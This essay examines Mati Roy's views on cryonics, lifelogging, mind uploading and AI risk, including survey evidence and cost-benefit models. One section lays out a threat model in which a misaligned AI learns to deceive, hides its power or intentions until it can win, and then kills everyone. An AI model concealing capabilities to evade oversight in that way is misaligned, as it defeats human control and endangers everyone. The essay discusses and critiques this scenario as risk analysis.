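# Mati Roy on cryonics, life extension and AI risk

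## Who Mati Roy is and what they have done for cryonics

Mati Roy is an advocate of cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperature after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them. They write about cryonics and artificial intelligence (AI), mainly on LessWrong, an online forum about rational thinking and AI, and have worked at the AI companies OpenAI and xAI. Roy expects advanced AI to determine whether preserved people are ever revived, and they came to see misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) as the most likely cause of their own death.

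### How cryonics works and what it costs

A cryonics case begins once a doctor has pronounced death, ideally with a team already waiting at the bedside. Song and Dever, in *Brain Freeze*, describe the central step: technicians pump antifreeze through the blood vessels, so that they can cool the body without ice forming and crushing its cells. Cold slows chemistry, decay included. Song and Dever's rule is that every drop of 10 °C halves the rate of a reaction. From body temperature down to −196 °C, where liquid nitrogen boils, that makes about 23 halvings, or a slowing of roughly ten million times. A year in storage would then do about as much chemical damage as three seconds at body temperature. (The rule is rough, and at the cold end it understates the effect.)

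With enough antifreeze, tissue solidifies like glass instead of forming ice, which cryonicists call vitrification. Vitrification also does harm. The antifreeze can be toxic, clots can keep it out of parts of the brain, and large organs may crack as they cool to −196 °C.

Some providers use chemistry instead of deep cold. Aldehydes, the compounds pathologists use to fix tissue, lock proteins and membranes in place, so a fixed brain can be stored in a refrigerator. Fixation also leaves the brain biologically dead in a way nobody knows how to reverse, so revival would probably mean reading out its structure and rebuilding the person from it, in a new body or on a computer. The term "biostasis" covers both methods. With either, customers can often choose to preserve only the brain, on the view that it holds memory and personality and that future medicine could replace the rest of the body.

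No cryonics provider has revived anyone. The Cryonics Society, which exists to promote cryonics, concedes this in *Jordan Sparks* and adds that no mammal has recovered from long storage under similar conditions. Several hundred people are in storage, and a few thousand more have signed up. Prices vary widely. The Cryonics Institute, an American provider, charges lifetime members as little as $28,000 for a whole body, according to the Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* (2026), while a newspaper gave $200,000 as the standard price. Life insurance can cover the cost. The LessWrong user mingyuan, who wrote *Cryonics signup guide #1* (2021), was 25 and healthy when she chose to have her head preserved by Alcor, a large provider in Arizona, and paid for it with a $200,000 policy.

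### Why LessWrong took it up

The case for cryonics on LessWrong's *Cryonics* page is that most of the information in a brain is still there shortly after the heart stops, so a good enough technology might reconstruct the mind even if the tissue is beyond ordinary repair. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI-safety writer who founded the forum, supported cryonics by 2007, when he published a short post congratulating Paris Hilton on reportedly signing up. *Timeless Identity* (2008) argued that a person does not consist in particular atoms, so replacing the atoms need not end the person. *You Only Live Twice*, later that year, and *Normal Cryonics* (2010) urged readers to sign up. The 2010 post drew 964 comments, not all of them friendly, and that August another user argued for spending the money on cost-effective charity instead.

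Roy came to this audience a decade later and took much of the argument for granted. Roy's contributions were mostly practical: lists, surveys, introductions and prices.

### Roy's work in the field

An undated biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page outlines Roy's work in cryonics. Roy founded CryoQuébec, a Montreal group, in 2017 and was its president until 2022. In the summer of 2018 they toured cryonics providers and laboratories and talked to about a hundred people in the field. They compiled a long timeline of cryonics in 2019. From 2019 to 2022 they sat on the board of Critical Care Research, a company that studies deep cooling for emergency medicine and cryonics, and also served as its interim chief executive. Its research director, Steven Harris, developed a protocol with which dogs recovered normal brain function after sixteen minutes without circulation at body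 temperature. Since 2021 Roy has also belonged to Alcor's trust committee, which puts them in line to act as trustee for certain members' money once those members are in storage.

Roy is therefore an insider, and their advice should be scrutinized as such. In December 2022 they disclosed on LessWrong that they had for years been helping people decide about cryonics and sign up for it, and that they now belonged to the Independent Cryonics Educators program, which supported this work financially. They added that they did not let this bias their recommendations.

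The program was a referral scheme, described in Alcor's *Independent Cryonics Educator (ICE) discount codes and compensation*. Anyone could join, hand out a personal code, and collect half of the first-year dues of each new member who used it. In Alcor's example, a 30-year-old paid $450 and the educator earned $225. New members got 10% off if the educator was a non-member, 25% if the educator was a basic member, and 50% if the educator was a member who had completed the paperwork and the funding. Roy's code gave 50%, so they had presumably made full arrangements with Alcor. The sums are small, and in their best-known advice, two years later, Roy referred readers to free services and not to Alcor, which is some evidence for the claim of not being swayed.

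The same December post shared a survey of cryonicists designed by Max Marty, which asked about death anxiety, politics, children, pets, attitudes to mind uploading and many other topics. The Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists* reports that he got 244 responses, mostly from online cryonics communities. The results therefore describe enthusiasts rather than everyone who has signed up. Marty published the third and final part of the results through The Cryosphere Press in June 2025.

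In June 2023, Roy created the Cryonics Career Survey, a version open to anyone of a poll about working in cryonics that was already given to participants in a yearly gathering for young cryonics members. The survey was for people who could offer skills, as employees or volunteers, and for people looking for a mentor. Roy listed vacancies from cryonics providers' websites below the survey, and told readers that becoming able to do useful research might be easier than they thought.

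Their other cause is lifelogging, the habit of recording one's life in detail. Roy treats it as a form of life extension, because the record might later help to repair or reconstruct a lost identity. In *What are articles on "lifelogging as life extension"?* (2020), they asked the forum for articles and answered with a bibliography that they kept up until December 2022. In the spring of 2021 they also organised online sessions for people to work on their lifelogs or cryonics paperwork together. In a more recent comment, Roy describes the day you start recording as "like a second birth", after which your future self no longer has a blackout in its history.

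### What kind of record this is

Roy has not written a book or a long essay on these subjects. LessWrong's cryonics page lists eighteen posts by Roy from May 2020 to July 2025. Several are questions, several more are links to other people's work, and the longest takes five minutes to read by the site's estimate. Much of Roy's other writing on these subjects is in comments and on their shortform, a LessWrong page where users post brief, often unfinished thoughts.

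Roy often labels such notes with an "epistemic status", a forum custom in which writers state how much they trust what they have written. Posting as Mati_Roy, they labeled one note about life after advanced AI "speculative, probably simplistic and ill defined". Another note describes a "fake-religion" in which everyone is a simulation one second away from Utopia, and it would be a mistake to treat this as Roy's actual view. Roy's comments on other threads are weaker evidence of their settled views than their titled posts, and even the posts tend to be quick. Roy opens *Cryonics is free* by saying that they had meant for months to write something nicer.

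### The ranked list

In a shortform note, Roy ranked ways to live longer under the label "current intuitions" and put signing up for cryonics sixth. Above it were, in order, sleeping well, lifelogging, research on "mind-readers" (presumably devices that record thoughts from the brain), investing to afford future therapies, and staying home. Below it were paying a cook or keeping one's weight down, hiring the decision theorist Wei Dai to research "modal immortality" (apparently the idea that a person might survive in some other possible world), paying a trainer, storing stem cells, moving near a cryonics facility, having someone watch for the moment of death, and funding research on plastination, which preserves tissue in plastic. Roy made an exception in brackets at the top, "cryo-first for older people".

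The note seems to date from the first years of the Covid pandemic, because a reply to it recommends supplements against the virus "right now". The timing probably explains why the note ranks staying home above cryonics.

Roy gave no reasons for the order, so what follows is inference. Age matters because cryonics helps only if you die, and a healthy thirty-year-old is unlikely to die this year. The young have the most to gain from starting a lifelog, however, because each unrecorded year is lost for good. Much of the list also concerns memory. It includes lifelogging and mind-readers, and as afterthoughts Roy added lucid dreaming, as a way to remember dreams, and drugs that might improve retention. Someone who only wanted their body to last would be unlikely to think of these. Roy seems to want to extend a remembered life, with cryonics as one of several means.

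The order can be challenged on Roy's own terms. Insurance is cheap for a healthy 25-year-old but may be out of reach after a bad diagnosis, so a young person who waits until cryonics tops the list may no longer be able to pay for it. Ranking lifelogging second also fits poorly with a joke Roy made elsewhere, that the lifelogging version of Yudkowsky's essay would be titled "You Only Live 1.5 Times". If a recording is worth half a second life and preservation might give a whole one, lifelogging must owe its rank to being cheap, more likely to work, or urgent. The last addition to the note, sleeping less to experience more, contradicts the first item, though Roy called it unimportant in the long run.

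### "Cryonics is free", and what became of the offers

*Cryonics is free* (2024), Roy's highest-scoring post on the subject, argues that price is no longer a reason to avoid thinking about preservation, and that nobody should die because of an objection they made up in five seconds and never checked.

Roy pointed to two offers of free brain preservation. Oregon Brain Preservation would preserve the brains of people in Washington, Oregon and northern California who joined its research program, and it also paid for transport and cremation of the body. In return, it took two small biopsies to measure how well the brain had been preserved. It turned away brains that had spent more than three days after death unrefrigerated, or more than fourteen days refrigerated. Cryonics Germany preserved brains "for humanitarian reasons" and left the body for an ordinary funeral.

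Readers first objected to the title. One pointed out that the free Oregon service used aldehydes and a refrigerator, and that the same organisation charged $5,000 to keep a brain at cryogenic temperature. Roy agreed and proposed a longer, less catchy title. Another reader thought the service sounded too good to be true and asked how it could be free. This is partly because the organisation's founder, Jordan Sparks, a dentist who grew wealthy from dental software, funds it. Andy McKenzie (2024), a researcher at the organisation, also explains in *Refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation* that storing fixed brains in fluid costs very little, which let the organisation offer the service free as part of a study.

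The strongest objection came from the head of Tomorrow.bio (also called Tomorrow Biostasis), a European provider that was then raising its price for a brain to €75,000. He had a commercial interest, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He argued that free services run on limited donations and will close if people who could pay use them. Another commenter predicted that the price would return to tens of thousands once enough people had signed up.

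The price did rise. Oregon Brain Preservation, now called Sparks Brain Preservation, has a standard price of $45,000 in 2026, plus $150 a year for membership. The Cryonics Society writes of the cheap offers, "Those days are gone", although Sparks still considers cases of hardship. Demand may not be the only cause, since the fee now pays for a rapid response anywhere in the continental United States, while the free program served at most three states. The German offer had shrunk even earlier. A reader who tried to sign up learned that the German group no longer stored brains itself, though it would still preserve a brain and send it to Oregon for free if the person could not afford to pay. It is unclear whether that arrangement continued after Oregon raised its price.

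Roy's advice for Europeans has held up better. They recommended Tomorrow Biostasis to anyone there who could afford it, and the company is still operating. In August 2026 its partner foundation in Switzerland received a storage unit, still in testing, that is meant to keep whole bodies at about −140 °C, where they should crack less than in liquid nitrogen.

That recommendation came at the end of a reply to a sceptic, who had asked how anyone could trust Cryonics Germany with a brain when it could not keep its website's security certificate in order. Roy answered that, whatever its failings, the group was a safer bet for a brain than a crematorium. This is a good reply to someone who demands guarantees, because the usual alternative is certain to destroy the brain. But it does not show that the provider is sound, and the sceptic had reason for doubt. Another commenter thought the neglected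 website might point to a lack of money or activity, and the group had indeed given up its own storage. The strength of Roy's reply also depends on the price. If preservation is free, being safer than a crematorium is nearly enough for anyone who would welcome revival, but a buyer paying $45,000 also needs some idea of how likely revival is.

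## What has to be saved for a future AI to revive someone

The LessWrong case for cryonics, and with it any hope of revival, rests on three premises:

1. A person is information. The structure of the brain holds their memories, personality and values, and restoring that structure, or an equivalent of it, restores the person.
2. Preservation slows the loss of this information so much that enough of it survives.
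3. A far more capable technology, probably advanced AI, will one day read what is left and rebuild the person, perhaps as an upload, a mind that runs on a computer and copies a particular brain.

Cryonicists who accept this also define death differently from doctors. They use information-theoretic death, the point at which no technology, however advanced, could recover the information that makes up a person. Someone could piece together a torn letter, but not a burned one whose ashes had been stirred. By this standard, a stopped heart is not death, and a person with a badly cracked brain may not be dead either.

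One LessWrong commenter thinks that damage from ice is probably irrelevant because a superintelligence will work out the mind from where the molecules ended up. The commenter argues that even a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, contains so many distinctive molecules that only a lot of decay would leave no trace of it. This may be right, but it is hard to test. The definition refers to every possible technology, so no present-day measurement can establish whether a person is past recovery.

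Different objections challenge different premises. If memory needs continuous brain activity, or if a copy would not be you, then a person is not (just) the information in a brain's structure. Clots and long delays before cooling cast doubt on whether enough survives. Doubts about whether anyone will be able or willing to do the rebuilding concern the technology. The common remark that you can't thaw a brain and expect it to work doesn't challenge any of these three premises, at least for people who expect to come back as uploads.

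### Does structure hold memory?

A preserved brain has lost its activity, but *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to think that long-term memory can survive this. Correlates of long-term memory survived cryopreservation in nematode worms and in slices of rabbit hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient and stop the circulation until the brain has no electrical activity, with little effect on memory or personality. Some avalanche victims have also survived long periods without blood flow to the brain. Short-term memory is less likely to survive.

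The surgical and avalanche cases show that brain activity can pause, but those brains were never filled with antifreeze or fixed with aldehydes. The worms were stored in deep cold and still showed behaviour they had learned beforehand, but a worm has only about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a person. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by a scientist who ran the worm study, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated the result. It also treats as unresolved whether structure alone would preserve memory, let alone identity.

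*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of neuroscientists from the late summer and autumn of 2024. The survey went to researchers who had published on the physical traces of memory and to people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference, and drew 312 responses, 230 of them complete. Respondents were asked to imagine a laboratory animal's brain preserved by aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which combines chemical fixation with deep cold, and to assume that everything had gone well. Their median probability that such a brain would keep enough information to decode, in theory, "at least some long-term memories" was 41%. Answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median is a poor guide to what a typical neuroscientist thinks.

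Reviving someone would also take far more than decoding one memory. A more relevant question was whether the preserved brain could, in theory, yield an emulation that accurately reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, with electrical recordings available only from other members of the species. The median answer was 40%, rising to 62% when respondents could assume detailed recordings from the same animal's brain cells. That version also included a map of the brain at whatever scale turns out to matter, so the recordings may not explain the whole rise. This gives some support to Roy's ranking of "mind-readers" above cryonics, though such recordings would be far richer than any diary or video.

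Only 12% of the memory researchers and 7% of the conference group responded. The memory researchers were less hopeful about decoding, with a median of 30% against 50%, but only 33 of them had responded and the difference was not statistically significant. Most respondents (70.5%) agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of the connections between neurons and their strengths, but they did not agree on how fine a level of detail someone would have to read. The median respondent gave even odds of a human emulation by about 2125. That question does not mention AI, which Roy is counting on.

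Doctors were more doubtful. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) surveyed 334 American physicians on an online platform. They considered an elderly patient whom a team had preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose scans and biopsies showed a brain intact down to the synapses. Their median estimate was a 25.5% chance that a significant amount of the information behind memory and personality was still there, so that revival might be technologically possible "even in the distant future". When the researchers asked more loosely whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 47% found it implausible and 28% plausible. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, but people who like the idea may have read more about it.

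Both surveys assumed excellent preservation, and neither covered what happens to the brain in storage or whether anyone eventually revives it, so the 25% is not a doctor's estimate of a customer's chance of waking up. Real cases usually start in worse conditions, because the law makes teams wait for the heart to stop. For patients who choose an assisted death, 44% of the physicians thought it should be legal to start preservation once the patient was unconscious, and 29% thought it should not. The researchers are not neutral. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing for the abolition of death, Kendziorra belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation, and McKenzie works on brain preservation in Oregon. Their numbers are still useful as evidence that many scientists and doctors do not regard the idea as absurd, but not as evidence that it works.

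### What a lifelog could add

A brain can lose a great deal before anyone preserves it. Matthew Barnett, in *The case for lifelogging as life extension* (2020), estimates that roughly 25 to 50 percent of people have dementia by age 85. A perfectly preserved brain with advanced Alzheimer's disease would still have gaps. Barnett argues that death is a process, so revival would be a matter of degree, and that recordings and writings could "fill in the blanks". For instance, if the damaged brain were consistent with several versions of a holiday, a video might show which one happened. One reader had assumed that Roy wrote this essay, and credited Roy with getting them to take lifelogging more seriously.

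Roy's own notes are mostly practical. Roy recommends file formats that are open, popular and resistant to decay, and has wondered whether an archive should be able to survive an electromagnetic pulse. Roy also suggested an annual Backup Day for copying everything to Blu-ray discs, then proposed a Backup Week after a reader worked out that a four-terabyte drive would take about 80 discs and perhaps more than a day.

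Without a brain, an AI would have only the record to work from, and many different people could have left the same record. Roy made a closely related point in a note about how to separate an agent's values from its beliefs. Behaviour alone isn't enough to separate them, because any set of values can produce any given actions when paired with suitable beliefs. Roy's example is a program that labels pictures of cats, which from the outside could be a human mind that longs for a flourishing life and is hopelessly wrong about how to get one. Roy didn't apply this to lifelogs in the note, but the inference seems hard to avoid. An AI could build someone who fits every recording, fill the remaining gaps with good guesses, and still produce a different person who only resembles the original.

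A commenter on Barnett's essay is more optimistic. They argue that much of the brain consists of general learning about the world and the body, which any functioning human shares, and that a comparatively small layer of preferences, personality and autobiography sets people apart. If so, a future AI could start from a generic human and would have much less to recover. But lifelogging misses the parts of a person's autobiography that happen while the recorder is off, and even a devoted lifelogger does not record most of their thoughts.

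Roy's lifelogging bibliography includes the claim that a controllable superintelligent AI might create "very accurate instances of your past self", and that lifelogging now would make this easier. The claim appears without an author's name under the heading "Mentioned", among works that Roy had collected, so it is probably a quotation. Its author remains unidentified, and it should not be cited as Roy's prediction.

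### Computing the dead back

In a shortform note headed "Can we compute back the Universe to revive everyone?", which they labelled "Extremely speculative", Roy considered whether a future civilisation could revive people who left neither a brain nor a record. The idea is that when a brain rots or burns, its information survives by spreading into heat, gas and light, which then affect other things. Someone who knew the exact state of everything the brain had influenced might be able to run the laws of physics backwards and recover the information.

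Roy sees two obstacles to scanning everything a brain has influenced. First, a full description of a region needs at least as much matter as the region contains, so the scanner has to be larger than what it scans, and it cannot scan itself. Second, the brain's influence can spread at up to the speed of light, so a scanner that sets out afterwards will never catch all of it.

A cryopreserved brain avoids both problems because its information "stays in one place", so the scanner only has to handle something the size of a brain. The exception is whatever decayed before cooling began, which has already scattered.

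Roy lists three more exotic ways to recover the lost information. First, if the universe one day collapsed, everything might come back within reach. Roy thinks this is unlikely to help, because a brain destroyed ten thousand years ago might by then be spread over the whole world, and one would have to compute the past state of all of it. Second, aliens outside the affected region might scan it during such a collapse. Third, if our world is a simulation, whoever runs it could run it in reverse. Roy then doubts the two options that rely on a collapse. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, information also leaks into parallel branches of history, so a single future has several possible pasts, and one might have to compute back from every branch at once.

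The note is about exact reconstruction, and the obstacles are weaker for an approximate one. Historians learn a good deal about the dead without scanning the planet, because letters and photographs hold copies of the same facts. Lifelogging makes such copies on purpose. If Roy is right, a person can be dead in the information-theoretic sense even though the information still exists somewhere in the universe, because nobody could ever gather it.

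### How much does forgetting matter?

Whether a partial revival is worth having depends on how much you care about memory. In 2020, Roy asked how many days of life, each forgotten as it ends, would be worth as much to you as 10 ordinary days. They were asking only about the value of the days themselves, leaving aside income or effects on other people.

Roy suggests that if X is small, you would value short-lived copies of yourself a lot, at least on some views of identity. A day you will completely forget is much like the life of a copy that exists for only one day. If X is large, you place almost no value on moments you completely forget, which presumably include some dreams and some drunken evenings.

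The replies varied widely. One person said between 11 and 20 days, since there is only so much you can build on in ten days, and added that people they knew with severe memory problems still enjoyed life. Another said about 10,000, provided the days were meaningfully different. A third said that no X was large enough. Roy did not give a number but mentioned two incompatible theories they found plausible. One is that a life is worth only as much as its longest version, so shorter copies add nothing. The other is that finite lives have no value. In a separate note on counting years of life, Roy would count dreams only if the dreamer remembers some of them. This suggests a fairly large X and would explain why Roy ranks lifelogging so high.

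A LessWrong commenter who had decided against cryonics wrote that they wouldn't mind losing quite a lot of information, because they want to keep their own first-person point of view. They saw no reason to care more about a functional copy of themselves than about a copy of a friend. Even a perfect brain scan or a perfect lifelog might not save what this person wants to keep.

### Would an upload be conscious?

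An upload might have all of a person's memories but no conscious experience. Under biological theories of consciousness, no machine can be conscious, but under functionalist theories one can be, provided its parts affect one another in the right way. Roy thinks uploads are "quite likely" conscious. They said so in a short LessWrong post after attending *MC0001*, CIMC's conference on machine consciousness in Berkeley on 29–31 May 2026, where some people had argued that uploads would be zombies, which behave exactly like conscious people but have no experience.

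In the post, Roy assumes for the sake of argument that you are preserved and revived as an upload, and that uploads are zombies, which behave like the original person but are not conscious. You would want to move to a material that supports consciousness, so your upload, which acts as you would, will have itself moved. "Problem solved", Roy writes, unless the interruption has already destroyed most of the value.

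Commenters asked how the upload could find out whether it was conscious, since it would insist that it was, just as you would. Roy answered that it would look at what it was made of, which led to a better argument. Suppose a philosophical argument convinces someone that uploads cannot be conscious. Their upload thinks the same way, so it accepts the argument and concludes that it has no experience. But if consciousness makes no difference to behaviour, the upload would conclude this even if it were conscious, so the sceptic must expect that they would deny their own consciousness if they became a conscious upload.

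That is odd but not contradictory. One commenter expected the sceptic's upload to claim to be conscious and drop the theory, and Roy conceded that this might well be right. In either case, the upload's testimony doesn't show whether it is conscious, because a duplicate of a believer will say it is conscious whether or not it is. The argument makes the sceptic's position uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that uploads have experiences.

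Roy originally called these uploads "p-zombies", but corrected the post on 2 June after commenters pointed out the mistake. A p-zombie is identical to a conscious person down to the last atom, but isn't conscious. Anyone who believes that everything is physical has to reject p-zombies, because no physical difference could explain the missing consciousness. A c-zombie also lacks consciousness, but it carries out the same computation in a different material, such as silicon, and consciousness might depend on that physical difference. The distinction matters because refuting p-zombies, as an essay Roy links to tries to do, doesn't rule out c-zombies.

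An AI trained on your lifelog would claim to be conscious, and to be you, because you said such things in the recordings. It could make those claims without carrying out anything like your brain's computation, so even a functionalist would have reason to doubt them.

One commenter had published on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causes and effects inside a system and implies that an upload on the wrong hardware would feel nothing. He wrote that he would upload anyway, because any chance of remaining conscious was better than none, and that Roy's idea of moving back later had convinced him. He made an exception for practical worries, such as losing control of his own life or being tortured forever.

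## How AI catastrophe or success changes the value of preservation

A preserved person needs a capable and willing AI to bring them back. Roy came to think that advanced AI would probably kill everyone first, which would make signing up for cryonics a much worse bet.

### Roy's forecast

In about 2020, Roy estimated a 21% chance that AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they then defined as AI better at any task than any human alive in 2020, would arrive before 2100. They estimated a 52% chance that it would never arrive, most likely because humanity would go extinct or "stop being simulated" first. On 19 March 2022, they recorded that someone had talked to them for many hours about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI keeps improving if developers just make models larger and train them on more data. Roy could now see a path to AGI by 2040.

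Roy quantified the change in a later shortform note, giving 18% to AGI before 2033, 18% to 2033–2043, 18% to 2043–2053, 18% to "2050-2070" (presumably a slip for 2053–2070, since the figures add up to 100%) and 28% to later or never. The median is about 2051. The note's date is uncertain. Roy wrote that their timelines had shortened "earlier this year", which fits 2022, but the ten-year windows and nearby notes about news from March 2023 suggest 2023.

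Part of the jump comes from a change of definition. The new forecast covers AGI "or AI strong enough to prevent AGI", and Roy counts killing everyone as a way of preventing it. Under the old forecast, that outcome would have counted as AGI never arriving.

Roy had also changed their mind about what would be hard for AI. By October 2021 they had noticed that they expected AI to beat humans at any game long before it could do any job, although a game is only a precisely defined task. They thought an AI wouldn't clean their home anytime soon, because it is hard to specify what "don't cause any harm in the process" means.

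Other forecasters also track AI's progress on well-defined work. The model behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) originally predicted the arrival of an "Automated Coder", AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Programming is closer to a game in Roy's sense than housework is, because a computer can run and test the result. Automating it is also much less demanding than doing all economically valuable work more cheaply than a human, which is what Roy usually means by AGI. The forecasters' timelines became slightly shorter in the 2026 update.

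### How Roy expects to die

In the same note, Roy wrote that they used to think the most likely cause of their death would be "an insufficiently good cryopreservation". This makes sense if death is information-theoretic, because an inadequate preservation would then be the cause of death. Roy now expected misaligned AGI to kill them instead. They also thought it likely that most people alive would die in an AI omnicide, Roy's word for the killing of all humans.

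Roy gave no probability for this, but the forecast implies a rough one. About half of the people alive in the early 2020s will have died of something else by 2070 or so, so an omnicide would have to come before then to kill most of them. Roy put 72% on AGI, or an AI that prevents it, by 2070. Omnicide would be more likely than not by that date only if such an AI killed everyone in about 70% of the cases where it arrives. Roy may have used "likely" loosely, but the implied probability is much higher than a small tail risk.

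The note mostly describes how this felt. Thinking about timelines made Roy feel sick to their stomach for the first time, though they said the fear was not debilitating. They imagined losing their phone connection and thinking little of it while a drone was already on its way. They also wondered whether people would think Roy had been wrong, because AI would be producing enormous wealth up to the end. Roy was focusing more on AI as a result, but wrote that they still supported cryonics.

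### Why Roy doubts there will be a warning

People who expect governments to get AI under control often count on a "warning shot", an AI disaster bad enough to frighten everyone but small enough to survive. In a note labelled "simplistic" and "thinking out loud", Roy argues that a misaligned AI acting on its own probably won't provide a big one:

1. An AI of human-level intelligence, or perhaps less, can learn to deceive.
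2. An AI at that level generally can't do damage on a scale that humanity would notice.
3. So any warning that comes before AI learns to deceive will be small.
4. After that, a misaligned AI hides its power or its intentions until it is confident of winning, and then kills everyone.

Roy allows one exception, in which an AI that suspects other AIs are hiding too might strike early for fear of a rival striking first. Roy isn't very hopeful about this either, because several AIs fighting for control might do too much damage for humanity to regroup. A 2026 essay written for Nectome, a brain-preservation company, describes a better scenario, in which a hasty AI causes war and chaos but fails, and governments respond by banning civilian AI.

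The fourth step is hard to test because nobody would have a record of an AI that hid successfully. Hiding would also be difficult for the AI. Deception involves several skills, and a model might lie well to a user but badly to an investigator who can inspect its internal workings. Every misaligned AI would also have to judge correctly that it was not yet strong enough. With many companies training many models, one overconfident model could provide the warning that Roy doubts will come.

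Roy put more hope in the effects of crimes that people commit with AI tools. Such misuse could lead governments to regulate AI heavily, perhaps to nationalize it, and some of those rules might also stop a careless developer from building a misaligned AGI. Roy assumed that carelessness was much more likely than malice to end in catastrophe, but that rules against malice would be easier to spread. On those assumptions, the best rules to campaign for would prevent both.

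### What catastrophe and early success do to the odds

Roy never published a formula for what all this does to cryonics. A simple one, which is not Roy's, gives the chance that signing up makes the difference between missing a good future and living in it:

gain = d × (1 − c) × r

Here *d* is the chance that you die before AGI, *c* is the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe, and *r* is the chance that revival works if there is no catastrophe. With *d* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.25, cryonics adds 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.25, or 6.75 percentage points, if *c* is 0.1. If *c* is 0.9, it adds 0.75 points, a ninth as much.

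A good AGI that comes early also lowers the gain, because you are more likely to live to see it without help. The table keeps r at 0.25 and uses rough, illustrative values for d.

| Person and arrival of AGI | d | Gain if c = 0.1 | Gain if c = 0.5 | Gain if c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, AGI in 10 years | 0.02 | 0.45% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| Aged 30, AGI in 40 years | 0.2 | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
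| Aged 80, AGI in 10 years | 0.6 | 13.5% | 7.5% | 1.5% |

If AGI is ten years away, an 80-year-old who is almost certain of catastrophe still gains more from cryonics than an optimistic 30-year-old. This fits the exception in Roy's ranking of ways to live longer, "cryo-first for older people". A young person who expects AGI soon has two separate reasons to care less about cryonics: the risk of catastrophe and the low chance of dying before AGI arrives.

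The formula assumes that a catastrophe destroys preserved people along with everyone else, and that a good AGI saves everyone who is still alive when it arrives. The second assumption is too generous, because AGI may take years to produce cures. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates how long it will take to get from AI able to do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to AI that clearly outclasses the most brilliant people in nine fields out of ten. It gives a 50% chance that this will take less than four years and a 25% chance that it will take ten years or more. An 80-year-old could easily die in that time, so d should cover the time until the cure. If AGI never comes, d is close to 1 and revival depends on some other technology.

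The value of r is also generous, because it matches the American physicians' median for a very well preserved brain and leaves out everything that could go wrong afterwards. Finally, the formula wrongly treats the three quantities as independent. An early AGI lowers d, but it also raises r by shortening the time in storage.

### Is support for cryonics out of date?

In *Cryonics support is a cached thought?*, Martin Randall suspected that support for cryonics had become a "cached thought", LessWrong's term for a conclusion that people repeat from memory without checking whether it still follows. In 2010 Yudkowsky had called parents "lousy" if they could afford to sign up their children for cryonics and didn't. He later became more pessimistic about AI and quieter about cryonics, but Randall had not noticed others publicly changing their minds. Randall accepted that cryonics was still the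 right choice under some preferences and beliefs, but he had expected that choice to become less common.

One commenter tested this criticism with a script that calculates the costs and benefits of signing up. They moved the date of "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends life faster than people age, to 2030. This early success alone made the expected value of signing up negative at every age, and it remained negative when they added a 40% existential risk before 2035.

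The words "every age" are hard to believe, however. The script used a 5% chance of resuscitation and a future lifespan of about 4,000 years. With those inputs, an 80-year-old with a 30% chance of dying before 2030 would gain 60 expected years of life (0.3 × 0.05 × 4,000). Other inputs may greatly reduce this figure, but the comment doesn't mention any that obviously would.

Another commenter pointed out that short timelines also help cryonics, because a preserved person needs society to stay stable until revival and an early AGI shortens the wait. If storage has a 1% chance of failing each year, a brain has a 37% chance of lasting a century but a 90% chance of lasting a decade. For someone who dies tomorrow, cutting the wait from a century to a decade would offset a rise in c from 0.1 to about 0.64. Someone replied that rapid change may itself make society less stable, so a year of storage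 during the arrival of AGI could be riskier than an ordinary one. The commenter who raised the point about waiting did not claim that it settles the matter, and another agreed that cryonics seemed less likely to work overall than it had a few years earlier.

The next argument was that if you expect AGI soon and probably doom, saving for retirement makes less sense, so you might as well spend some of the savings on cryonics. Somebody answered that retirement savings and cryonics are both purchases for the future, and that the money should go on holidays and sabbaticals instead. The reply was that some people already spend about as much as they usefully can on being happy now, so cryonics is cheap for them.

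Annabelle, who would "confidently bet" on a 90% chance of existential catastrophe, raised the same question on LessWrong shortform. Annabelle asked how cryonics could make sense if most catastrophes would destroy the preserved people and a misaligned AI might revive the rest. One reply compared signing up to planning for an ordinary next 10 or 20 years, because the plan helps if those years come and dropping it does nothing to make extinction go better. An Alcor member conceded that the more likely they were to die in an AI catastrophe, the worse a deal cryonics was.

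As with ordinary planning, you should judge cryonics by the futures in which it can help. But you pay for it in all of them, so a 90% chance of doom can still make it a bad purchase. Paying through insurance reduces the potential loss a little, because annual premiums stop if the world ends, while a fee paid in advance is already spent.

### The essay for Nectome

The Nectome essay discloses that the company liked an earlier piece by its author and hired them to write more. The author works mainly at an organisation Yudkowsky founded and shares most of his worries about AI. The essay asks whether a preservation plan makes sense if AI brings utopia or extinction, if progress slows, or if the world muddles through.

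Although Nectome sponsored it, the essay says bluntly that Nectome "doesn't matter very much" if humanity goes extinct. If a utopia arrives soon, the essay concedes that many young people would be fine anyway, but parents, grandparents and children with cancer might die just before it. If progress slows down, preservation is worth about as much as it was before anyone worried about AI. If the world muddles through, the essay favours Nectome's chemical method, because fixed tissue can survive power cuts, broken supply chains and even the end of the company. Permafrost would be cold enough to store it. This is a real advantage over liquid nitrogen, which someone has to keep topping up, but it is also the sponsor's selling point.

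The essay also argues that having a plan for preservation makes people more patient and less reckless, and the author reports gaining some peace of mind from it. A LessWrong reader called the piece beautiful as poetry but its cost-benefit analysis shallow. The criticism seems fair, since the essay supports the psychological benefits with personal experience and doesn't estimate their value.

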